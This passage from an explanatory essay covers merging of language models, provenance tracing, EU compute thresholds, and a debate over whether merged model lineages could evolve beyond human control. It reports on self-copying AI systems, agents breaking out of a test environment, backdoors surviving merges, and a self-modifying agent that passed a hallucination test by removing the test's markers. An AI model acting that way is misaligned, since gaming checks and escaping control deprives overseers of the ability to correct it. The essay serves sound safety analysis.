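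The parent models, R1 and V3-0324, were compatible because DeepSeek had trained both from the same base. Each is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights. Many of its layers contain a large number of alternative blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each word or piece of a word, so only about 37 billion weights are active at a time. Klagges and colleagues at TNG describe in *Assembly of Experts* (2025) how they took the routed experts from R1 and everything else from V3-0324, including the attention components and the experts that are always active. They did no further training.

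The merged model scored about as well as R1 on their tests while producing about 40 per cent fewer words and word pieces. Neither parent offered this useful combination, but it isn't a new ability in the sense of solving problems that both parents fail. The result also shows that merging can work at hundreds of billions of weights when the parents are close relatives, which answers one doubt about the experiments on small models.

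Klagges and colleagues made a series of other mixtures, and nearly all of them worked. Some traits changed gradually as R1's share rose, while others appeared abruptly. For example, the markers R1 puts around its reasoning appeared at a share of about half. Refusal might change gradually or abruptly. If it can disappear abruptly, a tester who checks mixtures at 30 and 70 per cent could not safely guess what happens at 50.

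TNG followed this in July 2025 with R1T2 Chimera, which combines the first Chimera's two parent models with R1-0528, a newer version of R1. Like the first Chimera, it was merged directly from DeepSeek's own models. It scored about 78 on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 71.5 for the original R1 and 81 for R1-0528.

The main tests in *Assembly of Experts* covered mathematics and general conversation. For R1T2, TNG also cited results from SpeechMap, a project that records which models decline to discuss controversial political topics. R1T2 was more reserved than the first Chimera but less so than R1-0528. This fits the pattern of merged models being more cautious than one parent and less cautious than the other, but reluctance to discuss politics differs from refusal to help build a weapon.

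By the end of May 2025, the first Chimera was processing billions of tokens (words and word pieces) a day on Chutes, a platform that runs open-weight models for customers. This is unusually clear evidence of demand for a public merge, and the model came from an identifiable company.

### Merging inside AI companies

Companies also merge models before release. In *Command A* (2025), a technical report on its 111-billion-weight model for business customers, the Canadian company Cohere describes merging as a way to organise the work. After initial training, separate teams each fine-tuned a copy of the model for one area, such as code, mathematics, multilingual text, answering from retrieved documents or safety. Cohere merged these specialists into one model, used reinforcement learning to train a second set of specialists from it, and merged again. It then put the whole model through a final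 round of training.

Merging lets Cohere's teams work without waiting for one another. If the code team improves its data, Cohere can retrain only the code specialist and repeat the merge, whereas a single joint training run would have to start over. The company can also change how much each specialist contributes without more training.

Cohere merged its models under conditions about as good for safeguards as merging allows. It trained all the parents itself, made safety one of the specialities, tested the safety of the finished model and trained it further after the last merge. A hobbyist who merges strangers' models with the same arithmetic has none of these protections, which matter because averaging can weaken refusals that only one specialist has, as it did in Kozodoi and colleagues' merges.

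Simpler merging is common among large developers. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports averaging the weights of models from different training experiments at several stages, and Google did something similar for Gemma 2. These merges are closer to Wortsman and colleagues' soups than to Cohere's combination of specialists, because the parent models had been trained for much the same task.

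Hugging Face lists Llama 3 and Gemma 2 as base models with no parents, and thousands of variants descend from them, but both were made partly by merging. The public record of a model's lineage starts with the first model its developer chose to publish. Merging alone can't be what makes a model hard to control, because Meta's and Google's ordinary releases would then already be hard to control.

### What the records miss

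The family trees depend on uploaders declaring each model's parents, and doing so truthfully. Laufer and colleagues could link two models only if somebody had recorded the relationship. It is hard to judge how many links are missing. In the spring report, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, and over 200,000 models when it included everything tagged Qwen. Some of the roughly 87,000 additional models may carry the tag for another reason, such as using the same design, but others are presumably variants whose parent nobody declared. Researchers can recover some missing links by comparing weights, but they need the weights of both models.

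Merges are especially easy to record incorrectly because the uploader has to declare several parent models. If the uploader lists only one, the merge looks like a fine-tune, and the network is missing the link that would have joined two branches. Some parent models also disappear when their owners delete them or make them private.

A study of Hugging Face can't include private models. A company or a criminal can download two open-weight variants, merge them on their own computers and use the result without publishing anything. Such a study also leaves out models hosted only on other sites, such as China's ModelScope.

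Downloads are a rough guide to use. Lambert and Brand explain that Hugging Face counts requests for a model's files. An automated test that fetches a small model every night adds hundreds of downloads a year even if nobody reads the model's output, while a company that serves a large model to a million customers may download it only once. For example, Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and by January it was producing 27.2 per cent of the text that OpenRouter, a service connecting customers to many models, recorded for its ten most used open models. The model's download figures did not reflect that level of use.

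OpenRouter's numbers are closer to actual use, but they cover only one service's top ten open models each month. Neither source would include a merge with a few thousand devoted users, or one that somebody downloaded once and passed on by memory stick.

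## Tracing, withdrawing and regulating models with several parents

A merged model's parents can be identified by reading what its uploader declared, comparing its weights with those of possible parents, or looking for a mark that a parent's owner planted in advance. The declaration is the easiest to use and can list several parents, but it is optional and nobody verifies it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites work by Horwitz and colleagues in which more than 60 per cent of the models on Hugging Face had no documented parent. That figure does not count models whose declared parents are false.

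Records rarely help settle disputes over a model's origin. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE closely resembled Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. One statistical pattern across the two models' layers had a correlation of 0.927, compared with the usual 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied the charge, the group's analysis disappeared from the web, and no neutral party could rerun it.

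### Reading the parents out of the weights

Bin Adil and Aamir built a free tool for such cases. It reads about half a million numbers from each large block of weights, always at the same positions, so it can directly compare any two models of the same shape. For a 7-billion-weight model, this takes about two minutes and a download of 100 to 300 megabytes, compared with about 15 gigabytes for the full model. Related models have nearly the same values at the sampled positions. A compressed copy of Mistral-7B had a similarity of 0.998 with the original and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape.

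In a test on 13 models with well-documented origins, the tool ranked the right parent first among eight candidates every time. It wrongly matched none of 107 unrelated pairs. Because these samples are small, the tool could still miss up to a fifth of parents and wrongly match nearly 3 per cent of unrelated pairs (at 95 per cent confidence).

The test included one model with merges in its ancestry, AlphaMonarch-7B. The tool placed it in the Mistral family but did not detect the merging, because it flags a merge only when the weights match bases from two different families. The ordinary scan therefore misses merges within one family, the most common kind.

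A separate function recovers the recipe of a merge if the user names the possible parents. It looks for the shares a, b and so on that best fit

merge − base ≈ a × (task vector of A) + b × (task vector of B) + …

In the earlier four-weight example, parents A and B had task vectors of (0.8, −0.1, 0.5, 0.6) and (−0.1, 0.7, 0.4, −0.3). A merge with 70 per cent of A and 30 per cent of B changes the base by (0.53, 0.14, 0.47, 0.33), and no other pair of shares gives those four numbers. Subtracting the base is essential because the full weights of two sibling models are more than 99 per cent similar, so a little noise could otherwise shift the estimated shares greatly.

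Bin Adil and Aamir tried this on two merges whose makers had published the recipes. Monarch-7B has three parents with shares of 36, 34 and 30 per cent, and the tool estimated 37.1, 34.7 and 29.1. NeuralPipe-7B-slerp mixes two parents in proportions that vary from layer to layer, and the tool's estimates for the attention components were all within five percentage points.

Comparing weights can identify several parents and their shares, though two merges are too few to estimate an error rate. The tool certified only one of the two as a merge. To certify a merge, it requires the mixture to remove at least 30 per cent of the mismatch that the best single parent leaves, because an ordinary fine-tune can reach about 25 per cent when someone tests it against an irrelevant second parent. Monarch, the merge it missed, reached 22 per cent; its makers had used DARE, whose random deletions add noise.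 Bin Adil and Aamir accept such misses because they consider a false accusation worse.

The tool's answer also depends on which candidate parents are on its list. When the list for AlphaMonarch included its ancestor Monarch, the tool gave Monarch a share of 100 per cent. When the list contained only more distant ancestors, it gave one of them 44 per cent, which reflects shared ancestry and not how AlphaMonarch was merged. The tool could make the same error if a parent model has been deleted or was never published. Building a fuller list is mostly a matter of effort. The reference database has 37 base models, and at two minutes per model, one computer would take about 40 days to add the roughly 29,000 Qwen fine-tunes recorded on Hugging Face.

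The method fails on stacked merges because their layers no longer line up with the parents' layers. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can also reorder its hidden units, which disrupts position-by-position comparison. One of the tool's four measures is unaffected by reordering, so a mismatch between the measures is a warning sign.

None of this works on a model that a company keeps on its own servers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that needs only the model's answers. It checks whether the suspect model's outputs match those of a possible parent more often than they match those of a set of control models. A user could run the test once for each suspected parent of a merge, but models that share a base tend to agree anyway, so two positive results would not prove that both candidates went into the merge.

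### Marks that an owner plants in advance

An owner can also fingerprint a model, which means training it to give unusual answers to secret prompts and later putting those prompts to any model suspected of descending from it. In *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026), the fingerprint is a string of bits that the owner reads back from the model's answers. The researchers merged a fingerprinted model with an unmarked fine-tuned one in nine proportions. The table gives the percentage of bits they recovered; guessing would get about half.

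| Share of the fingerprinted parent | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARE with task arithmetic | 69.0 | 87.5 | 96.9 | 99.0 | 100 |
| DARE with TIES | 99.0 | 99.5 | 100 | 99.0 | 100 |

When the fingerprinted parent made up a tenth of the merge, task arithmetic garbled 31 per cent of the fingerprint's bits and TIES only 1 per cent. TIES probably did better because it restores changes that only one parent holds. Averaging ten parents equally would give each a tenth of the weight, so a fingerprint could become unreliable in the merges whose ancestry is hardest to trace.

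*Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) reports perfect results for a new fingerprinting method in every mixture tested, while an older method, TRAP, fell to chance and two others were erratic. But the test was easy, because it mixed Qwen3-1.7B-Base with Qwen3-1.7B, Alibaba's tuned version of that base. Every mixture therefore descended entirely from the model whose fingerprint the researchers were looking for.

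A fingerprint identifies only the parent that carries it. A merged model could in principle reveal two marked parents if their owners chose different prompts and neither mark damaged the other. Each of these experiments marked only one parent, so neither tested this.

### Why nobody can recall a model

A downloaded model runs without contacting its developer, so the developer cannot switch it off. Deleting the model's page, or persuading hosting companies to stop running it, only makes the model harder to get.

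Casper and colleagues discuss more restricted ways to release a model, which they see as possible trial stages before a full release. A developer could keep some layers on its own servers, tie the model to particular hardware, or encrypt it so that it accepts only inputs the developer has processed. These measures would probably prevent merging too, since a merging program needs to read all the weights. However, this kind of encryption is practical only for models with up to tens of millions of weights, and attackers might reconstruct the layers that a developer holds back.

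Deleting a flawed parent leaves the merges already made from it unchanged and removes the page that their records point to. How much of the flaw those merges inherit depends on where it came from. A flaw in the shared base passes on undiluted, as a safeguard does, while one from a single parent's fine-tuning is diluted. After three rounds of equal merging with unaffected partners, an eighth of the original change to the weights is left, which may still be enough to preserve the flaw. A backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour planted by an attacker, is a trained response to a secret prompt, and so is a fingerprint. If a fingerprint can survive almost intact when its model makes up only a tenth of a merge, a backdoor might as well. Casper and colleagues warn that when a model passes through many hands, more people have the chance to insert a backdoor, and it is harder to establish who is responsible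 for the harm.

Owners of merged models do have a cheap way to apply a repair. If the developer publishes a corrected parent that still has the same shape, then for plain averaging and task arithmetic

repaired merge = merge + s × (corrected parent − flawed parent)

where s is the flawed parent's share. This gives exactly what repeating the merge would give. For later generations the shares multiply, so a parent with 30 per cent of a model that became half of another has s = 0.15. The formula is only approximate if someone has fine-tuned the model since, and it fails for TIES, where a corrected parent can change the vote on each weight. The harder part is getting people to use it. Each owner would have to hear about the flaw, know the share and publish a new version, and many of them have long since moved on to other models.

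A repository could search for affected models itself. But Casper and colleagues note that sites such as Hugging Face already struggle to find and remove models that break their rules, and that nobody has a good way to test thousands of models for safety.

### The EU's one-third test

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops it and puts it on the EU market under their own name. Providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models "with systemic risk" have further duties, including risk assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. It does not specify when a person who modifies someone else's model becomes a provider.

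The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill that gap. Modifiers become providers only if they significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Using more than a third of the original model's training compute for the modification indicates such a change. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

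Merging takes far less compute than the one-third threshold. Training a 7-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²³ operations, which puts the threshold at 2.1 × 10²³. Averaging two such models takes 1.4 × 10¹⁰ operations, or one 15-trillionth of the threshold. Even an evolutionary search in which a thousand candidates each generated half a million tokens would use about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations, or one 30,000th of the threshold.

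The guidelines justify the indicator by saying that modifications typically involve training on additional data, so more compute means a bigger change. This reasoning does not hold for merging, which can raise scores a good deal without further training, as it did for the Japanese mathematics model. Since the one-third figure is only indicative, the European Commission could still decide that such a merge was a significant change. That looks unlikely, because the Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they pass the one-third mark.

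Under another part of the guidelines, anyone calculating whether a merged model has passed 10²⁵ operations must include the compute used to train its parents. Two unrelated parents that each took 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train would therefore produce a merge presumed to have systemic risk, even though each parent is below the threshold. However, parents that merge well usually share a base, and the guidelines do not specify whether to count the base's training once or twice. Counting it once seems more sensible, because the base was trained only once.

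If the parents' compute also counted towards the one-third test, almost any equal merge of two full models would pass, because the second parent took about as much training as the first. For ordinary models, the guidelines count only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", which seems to exclude the parents' compute. For models with systemic risk, they use the cumulative figure, so one could argue that the parents' compute counts.

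Passing would have modest consequences for most merges. A modifier's duties cover only the modification, and a merge has no new training data to summarise. Free and open-source releases are also exempt from most documentation duties unless they have systemic risk. In the Commission's view, a company that merges versions of its own model, as Cohere does, has made one model, and its existing duties continue.

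The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) criticises the Act for assuming a mostly linear chain from model to system to user, when developers now build on several models at once. It also expects compute to become a poor measure of risk. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) advises companies to track small modifications in case they add up to a new model. This would hardly help with merges, because even a thousand in a row use almost no compute.

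Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre, propose measuring behaviour instead. They would rate the original and the modified model on several broad capabilities and add up the differences:

distance = |change in capability 1| + |change in capability 2| + …

If a lineage drifts in the same direction for several generations, the distances add up, so someone comparing a later model with the original would eventually notice. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave the threshold to policymakers. A merged model also has more than one original, and may be close to one parent and far from another.

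A more serious gap for safeguards is that the measure covers a model's capabilities but not its inclinations. A merge that kept every capability but no longer refused any request would have a distance of zero. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's inclinations, and hence its risk, can change while its capabilities stay the same, but they leave measuring this to future work.

The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) amended the Act in July to simplify how it is applied. The one-third test comes from the guidelines rather than the Act, so the Commission can revise it without new legislation. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that in April the Commission had not committed to updating the 10²⁵ threshold, although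 experts and EU governments had urged it to and tens of models were about to pass that threshold.

In the United States, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 also uses a compute threshold. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications. But its duties apply to developers who train at that scale, so they would not cover a person who merges downloaded models on a laptop.

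### Thresholds for "evolvability"

Compute is a poor indicator of whether models are copying themselves and changing as they do. Rana and Singh (2026) proposed assessing this directly in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a July letter to the journal *PNAS* responding to an article by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry on AI systems that evolve. They argue that regulators should ask whether a system contains a working evolutionary loop, and should check at least five properties. The table applies these properties to a public repository of merged models and to an automated pipeline that merges models, scores them and runs the winners.

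| Property | Public repository | Automated pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Makes new copies or running instances autonomously | No, people or their software do this | Yes, if it starts the winners itself |
| Passes on traits that persist | Yes, in the weights | Yes |
| Produces variation, for example by merging | Yes | Yes |
| Has selection pressures, such as benchmarks | Yes, through rankings and downloads | Yes, through the fitness function |
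| Can act on its surroundings, for example through a browser or cloud account | No, stored files do nothing | Only if someone gives the models such tools |

A repository therefore has three of the five properties but lacks the two that would let its models spread by themselves. Despite its title, Rana and Singh's letter gives no numerical thresholds for how many properties make a system risky, or how much of each, so two assessors could disagree about the same pipeline.

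Rana and Singh's conditions for release are more concrete. Developers of high-impact agentic systems would have to keep lineage records that cover merges, run the systems in isolation, log risky actions independently and test in advance that they can shut the systems down. No system could acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. A repository could require lineage records from uploaders, and a tool like Bin Adil and Aamir's could check some of them. Rana and Singh also want every variant to be signed and revocable, but downloaded copies of an open-weight model would run just as well after its developer cancelled the signature.

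## The argument over whether merged lineages could escape human control

Stored models can't spread by themselves, so anyone who argues that merged lineages could escape human control has to explain how they would start spreading without human help. The argument has six steps, and people can bring about the first five on their own.

| Step | What it needs | How things stand with merged models |
|---|---|---|
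| Variants differ | People who fine-tune models | There are hundreds of thousands of public variants |
| Merging combines their traits | A person or program to run the merge | It works between close relatives, with some loss |
| Somebody selects which models to keep | People, or a scoring rule that people wrote | Leaderboards, downloads and evolutionary searches do this |
| Copies of the chosen models spread | People who download and run them | It happens, though most variants have almost no users |
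| Selection favours traits that conflict with human control | People who want such traits, or who don't test for them | Models without safeguards are popular |
| Copying continues without people's consent | An AI system that copies itself, and computers to run the copies | Merging supplies neither |

Without the last step, harmful models might become widespread, but people would have made, copied and run every one of them. The last step could also happen to a model that nobody had merged.

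### Natural selection without self-copying

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives the best-known general version of the argument. Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. He thinks AI systems will meet all three. The resemblance doesn't have to come from reproduction, since a company that imitates a rival's successful system also passes on its traits. Competition between companies and between armies determines which systems spread. His argument therefore doesn't require an AI that copies itself, at least at first.

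He then argues that the winners will tend to be selfish, meaning that they spread their own kind at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. An AI told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it, so it will often do better for its owner. People are also more likely to keep an AI that has become part of daily operations and is awkward to switch off. As owners delegate more decisions to stay competitive, AIs gain more influence over what their successors are like.

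Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

change in the average = [Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)] / average of w

For each model, z is the value of the trait, w is the number of descendants, and Δz is the difference between the descendants' average value and the model's own. The first term, the covariance of w and z, is the effect of selection. The second term, an average over all the models, is the effect of how descendants are made. Suppose one variant refuses 90 per cent of harmful requests and has one descendant, while another refuses 50 per cent and has three. If the descendants are exact copies, the average refusal rate falls from 70 per cent to 60. If every descendant also loses five points because merging diluted its refusals, the average falls to 55.

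Public repositories of merged models meet Lewontin's conditions, but so do pedigree dogs, which remain under human control. The equation applies just as well when a breeder arranges every mating. Hendrycks's argument therefore also depends on the claim that competition rewards selfishness. That claim is plausible for AI systems that run a company's operations, but it has little to do with merging, since a merged model on a disk is as easy to delete as any other file.

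The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich answered Hendrycks in 2025. In an abstract reprinted in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), they accept that AI development satisfies the minimal definition of natural selection. But they argue that the more that intelligent planners direct an evolutionary process, the less it resembles evolution in the wild. They call the directed kind domestication, and point out that people can select AIs for obedience even in a ruthless market. They agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs could be a grave danger if they went feral and reproduced without supervision.

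On this view, an animal is domesticated if humans control its reproduction. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* gives house cats as a borderline case, because most roam and choose their own mates. A merged model is more domesticated than a cat by that standard, since a person, or a program that a person started, chooses which models to combine.

### Breeders and ecosystems

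*Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 *PNAS* paper by the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels, draws a similar distinction. In its breeder scenario, people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction. In its ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and control erodes. The paper argues that selfish replication in such an environment reliably produces cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems.

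Their evidence includes Tierra, a digital world that Tom Ray built more than 30 years ago. Small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, without being scored against a goal. Parasites evolved that skipped the resource-intensive copying steps and took what they needed from their neighbours. Hosts that resisted the parasites and parasites of the parasites then evolved, all without anyone designing them. But Ray's programs, unlike merged models, could copy themselves from the start.

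According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, Müller and colleagues' paper presents merging as a way to speed up evolution. They list model merges and adapters among the ways AI systems could preserve and recombine useful changes. They compare this with bacteria, which can pick up resistance genes from other lineages instead of waiting for the right mutation.

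The comparison with bacterial gene transfer fits merging less well than it fits another possibility raised in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026). A language model might predict what it needs to survive and replicate, then find suitable code and incorporate it, much as a bacterium takes a complete gene from a distant relative. Merging, by contrast, works best between close relatives and often dilutes what it transfers.

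A further argument about the breeder scenario is that breeding cows for milk doesn't make them any better at escaping, whereas developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, the advantage that lets people stay in charge. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* illustrates this with two diagrams, one of animals that remain controllable as breeders improve them and one of AI systems that become less controllable.

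In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that programmers have selected chess computers for ability for decades, and that these now play far better than any grandmaster but are no harder to control than before. He thinks a drive for dominance can only come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

The chess example shows that a system can be very capable without trying to escape. But it is weak evidence about the danger, because a chess program can only play chess. Developers now select models for their ability to write software and operate computers, which are the skills a model would need to copy itself, whether it was following a criminal's instructions or a badly specified goal. Merging probably adds little to these skills. In controlled experiments it typically improved scores by about a point, while each new generation of base models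 improves them far more.

### Many breeders or none

The part of the dispute most relevant to merging concerns open-weight models. Müller and colleagues object that Boudry and Friederich assume central control over copying and variation. With open weights, copying and modifying a model takes few resources, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which variants succeed. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they conclude, "This looks less like husbandry and more like ecology".

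Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people produced medieval crop varieties and the older dog breeds through separate and often unconscious choices, without a central programme. He adds that varied preferences should make it less likely that all the AIs end up alike, just as dogs have diversified.

Boudry is right that people do the selecting in model merging. They chose which Mistral variants to merge and which models without safeguards to download. His point about variety holds up less well, because many people selecting for the same trait can push a population in one direction as effectively as one person can. The hobbyists behind those Mistral merges were numerous and independent, but they mostly selected for the same leaderboard score.

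Müller and colleagues also argue that selection happens at several stages. A company may select a model for docility, and then platforms select for engagement and criminals for offensive capability. Boudry accepts this but calls it breeding by bad actors, comparable to tobacco companies designing addictive cigarettes. It matters whether people are doing the selecting, because the police can arrest a criminal who breeds malicious models and the market can punish a company, but nobody can deter a self-copying program in those ways.

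Merging can produce an unsafe model in a way that fits neither deliberate breeding nor blind competition for survival well. Suppose someone merges a model whose refusals another person removed, and selects the result only for its mathematical ability. The merged model can also lack those refusals without anyone noticing, even though nobody bred it to be unsafe. Similarly, dog breeders chose bulldogs for their flat faces and got dogs that struggle to breathe.

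### Controlling copying and inheritance

Müller and colleagues want to interrupt evolution at each of its stages. They would require human approval before an AI system could deploy or host itself. They would treat variants as genetic material by recording where adapters and merges come from and reviewing them. They would also make deception a disadvantage through routine testing, and they support licensing, audits and staged releases. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that they want the reproduction of AI systems to stay under "absolute and complete" central human control.

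Nobody can fully control the merging of models that are already public. A repository could review uploaded merges, but it could not stop people from merging models privately. Requiring approval before an AI deploys itself looks more useful, because a computer running a large model is easier to supervise than a file containing one. This requirement would also directly address the last step of the argument.

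They demand perfect control because partial control selects for whatever evades it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. If each round of clean-up removes 90 per cent of ordinary self-copying programs but only 10 per cent of those that hide well, and survivors of both kinds then multiply at the same rate, the ratio of hidden programs to ordinary ones grows ninefold every round. Hidden programs that start as one in 10,000 would outnumber the ordinary ones by nearly six to one after five rounds.

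That calculation holds only if the surviving merges multiply. A flawed merge that slips past a repository's safety test leaves no descendants unless people download it and build on it. Screening could still produce evasion if, for example, uploaders kept adjusting their merges until they passed. A repository can make this harder by changing the test questions and keeping them private.

### The July 2026 exchange

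Boudry published a shorter version of his criticisms in *PNAS*, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered on 2 July in *Reply to Boudry*. They begin with the precautionary principle, arguing that when some experts think society could collapse, regulators should prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm, and cites opposition to nuclear power and pauses in the use of a COVID vaccine as examples. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the two sides agree on the most important measure.

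Müller and colleagues also argue in their reply that people can test complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, so even careful breeders may miss a catastrophic fault that rarely appears. Boudry answers that breeders have always worked this way, choosing dogs by temperament and looks for millennia without knowing any genetics.

Müller and colleagues have the stronger statistical case. If a merged model gives no dangerous answers to 1,000 test prompts, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), which would mean 3,000 failures in a million similar requests. Merging adds to the problem because every merge is a new model, and its parents' clean test results don't carry over to it. Dog breeding is also a less reassuring precedent than it sounds, because a breeder who overlooks one vicious puppy has one vicious dog, while a fault missed in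 a popular merge is present in thousands of identical copies.

Müller and colleagues argue that deception gives AI systems leverage over people and could help them acquire further abilities, including replication. Boudry thinks current models only appear to deceive. In his view, they learned from human writing and continue a story in the way that fits, and a deployed model's future doesn't depend on whether anyone believes what it says. He says deception would evolve only if it were heritable and helped deceptive agents outcompete honest ones over many generations. He thinks it doesn't help them at present, since laboratories retrain models that behave deceptively.

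Public merges may already have come close to a crude version of what Boudry describes. Any model trained on a leaderboard's test questions looked better than it was, so people were more likely to choose it as a parent, and it could spread this way without intending anything. Boudry's point about retraining applies much better to laboratories than to repositories, where no one is responsible for retraining a stranger's merge. As Rana and Singh observe, deception matters more if deceptive variants can persist and recombine.

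The last answer, on self-copying, is the most important for the question of escape. Müller and colleagues cite one preprint in which AI systems replicated themselves without being explicitly prompted to, and another in which language models exploited weaknesses in other computers and copied themselves there without authorisation. They say this self-copying isn't yet a product of evolution, but that it allows for a transition to the ecosystem scenario. In April, according to The Brighter Side of News, they had still written that known agents could not fully self-replicate and that people provided all the maintenance AI systems need. Both statements can be true, because copying itself to a second machine doesn't give a program a lasting supply of computing power.

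Events have also weakened the claim that AI remains safely contained. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay cited agents running on OpenAI models that broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Such a break-in is a loss of control, but it would start a feral lineage only if the agents left behind copies that kept running and copying themselves.

None of these cases needed merging, so it has hardly any bearing on whether a model escapes. It could matter a good deal afterward, because it might affect how quickly an escaped population changes. A program that copies itself produces clones, which can't evolve until something makes them differ. An escaped open-weight model could create those differences by downloading its relatives and merging with them, which takes very little computation. It would still have to test the results, since lineages in Gilestro's experiment that merged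 at every opportunity without testing collapsed within six generations.

Boudry expects some AI to go feral eventually, by accident or through malice, and thinks it would be very hard to eradicate. He predicts a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AIs hunting the feral ones. He notes that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts and predators rarely eat all their prey. In a footnote, he concedes that humans are an exception, having helped wipe out several large animals. This is awkward for his argument because those animals faced a competitor much cleverer than they were.

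### When agents choose the variants

The breeder in all this is usually a person. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, a paper from November, model what happens when AI agents generate variants of themselves and decide how many to try. An agent's behaviour in the model is a single number, the probability of taking one of two actions. The environment changes so that the best value moves from 0.4 to 0.6, and only one individual in 10,000 already has the new value. The rest can catch up in three ways:

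- In Darwinian evolution, no lineage changes its behaviour. The few individuals that already behave correctly slowly outgrow the others.
- In Lamarckian evolution, each generation also closes 10 per cent of the remaining gap by learning, and its descendants inherit the improvement.
- In agent-directed evolution, the agent first generates n variants, each of which closes a random share of the gap, up to half. It keeps the best one and then learns as before.

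For the agent-directed case,

new gap = old gap × (1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.5 × U)

where U is the largest of n random numbers between 0 and 1. Lo and Zhao measure how much growth the population loses by behaving wrongly, a loss that shrinks roughly with the square of the gap. Cutting it to 1 per cent of its starting value takes about 145 generations in the Darwinian case, 22 in the Lamarckian and 6.2 in the agent-directed with one variant. Ten variants reduce this only to 3.9, because no variant can close more than half the gap.

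Lo and Zhao chose these settings as an illustration, so the numbers don't predict how fast real systems will improve. The lineages also reproduce asexually, so they never merge. Each merge could be counted as a variant, but merges often make a model worse, while every variant here moves in the right direction. A population of merged models can also run out of useful differences, which never happens to Lo and Zhao's agents.

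The result about faulty evaluation applies more easily to merging. If the evaluator has the wrong target, the agent approaches it as quickly as it would the right one, and faster if it tries more variants, while its measured performance keeps improving. The population recovers only because the few individuals with the correct behaviour eventually outgrow the rest. With a target of 0.55 instead of 0.6, their advantage is about half a per cent per generation, so they would need roughly 1,800 generations to make up half the population.

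Even that slow recovery wouldn't restore human control. Lo and Zhao define the correct behaviour as the one that makes a lineage grow fastest, and fast growth is what worries both Hendrycks and Müller and colleagues. Natural selection can correct an evaluator's mistakes about what spreads, but it has no tendency to bring the evaluator's judgments closer to what people want.

The Darwin Gödel Machine shows that people can control which AI agents reproduce and still select behavior they didn't want. Its agents rewrite their own code, and the ones that do well on programming tests produce more offspring. Boudry cites it as a case of domestication, since people set the tests and so determine which agents reproduce. Lo and Zhao describe one descendant that was tested for hallucinated tool use, in which an agent reports using a tool that it never used. The descendant got a perfect score by removing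 the markers that the test relied on.

An agent that picks the parent models, mixes them in different proportions and keeps the highest scorer is doing what hobbyists did by hand, only faster. If it works faster than people can run safety tests, untested merges will pile up. Letting the agent write the fitness function or score its own results would be a bigger change, because it would remove people's one remaining means of steering the process. Lo and Zhao recommend evaluating merges independently of the agents and limiting autonomous search if testing can't keep up.

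### What happened with the honey bees

Africanized honey bees are a good test of the comparison with breeding, because their breeder lost control of them. European honey bees coped badly with the Brazilian tropics, so in 1956 the geneticist Warwick Kerr brought in queens from Africa, hoping to cross the two and produce a productive, manageable bee. The following year, 26 colonies escaped from an apiary in São Paulo state. Their descendants bred with European bees as they spread through the Americas, reaching Texas in 1990.

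Crossing contributed less to this than readers might infer from the word "hybrid". The bees inherited their fierce nest defence and frequent swarming from the African parent, in which both traits had evolved by natural selection long before Kerr's project. In the tropics, the escaped population stayed mostly African in ancestry. Crossing mainly helped the African bees take over existing colonies, because their drones mated with the queens of European hives.

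Escape and natural selection contributed more. The honey bee colonies could already feed themselves, find nest sites and reproduce without a beekeeper, and those with African traits left more descendants in hot climates. Their spread slowed or stopped in cooler regions.

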